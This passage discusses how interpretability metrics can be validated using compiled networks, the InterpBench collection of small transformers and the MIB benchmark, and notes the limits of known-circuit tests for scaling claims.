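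Researchers could also use such networks to test measurement invariance, which is nearly impossible with ordinary models. They could build the same program into networks of different widths and score the same set of correct and partly wrong descriptions on each. Suppose making half the description wrong lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.5 in a narrow network, but only from 0.9 to 0.7 in a wide one. Since the mechanism and the errors are identical, the metric is half as sensitive in the wide network. If the program were not held fixed, size and mechanism would change together, because longer programs generally need larger networks.

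In a compiled network, each program variable has its own place in the activations, so a metric could do well there and fail on a model that packs many concepts into the same dimensions. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is meant to be more realistic. The transformers learn their weights by gradient descent, but the training also makes chosen parts carry out particular steps of a known algorithm and prevents other parts from affecting the answer. The resulting weights look more natural, but the networks lack the backup pathways that complicate necessity tests in ordinary models.

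The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) includes both a network whose mechanism is known and ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B. It tests methods for finding circuits and, separately, methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The circuit tests subtract the performance of a fully ablated model and use circuits that contain fixed fractions of the model's connections, which avoids two of the problems with comparing models of different sizes. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables.

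However, MIB has a known circuit only for its small InterpBench model. It relies on interventions for the ordinary models, so the strongest criterion is missing at the sizes that matter most for a scaling claim. One could check whether explanation methods rank in the same order on the known circuit as they do under interventions on progressively larger models. This comparison is possible because MIB uses the same task for all of them, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. But a task simple enough for GPT-2 may not use the abilities that make an 8-billion-parameter model harder to explain, so even a consistent ranking would be only modest evidence that a metric remains valid for those abilities.
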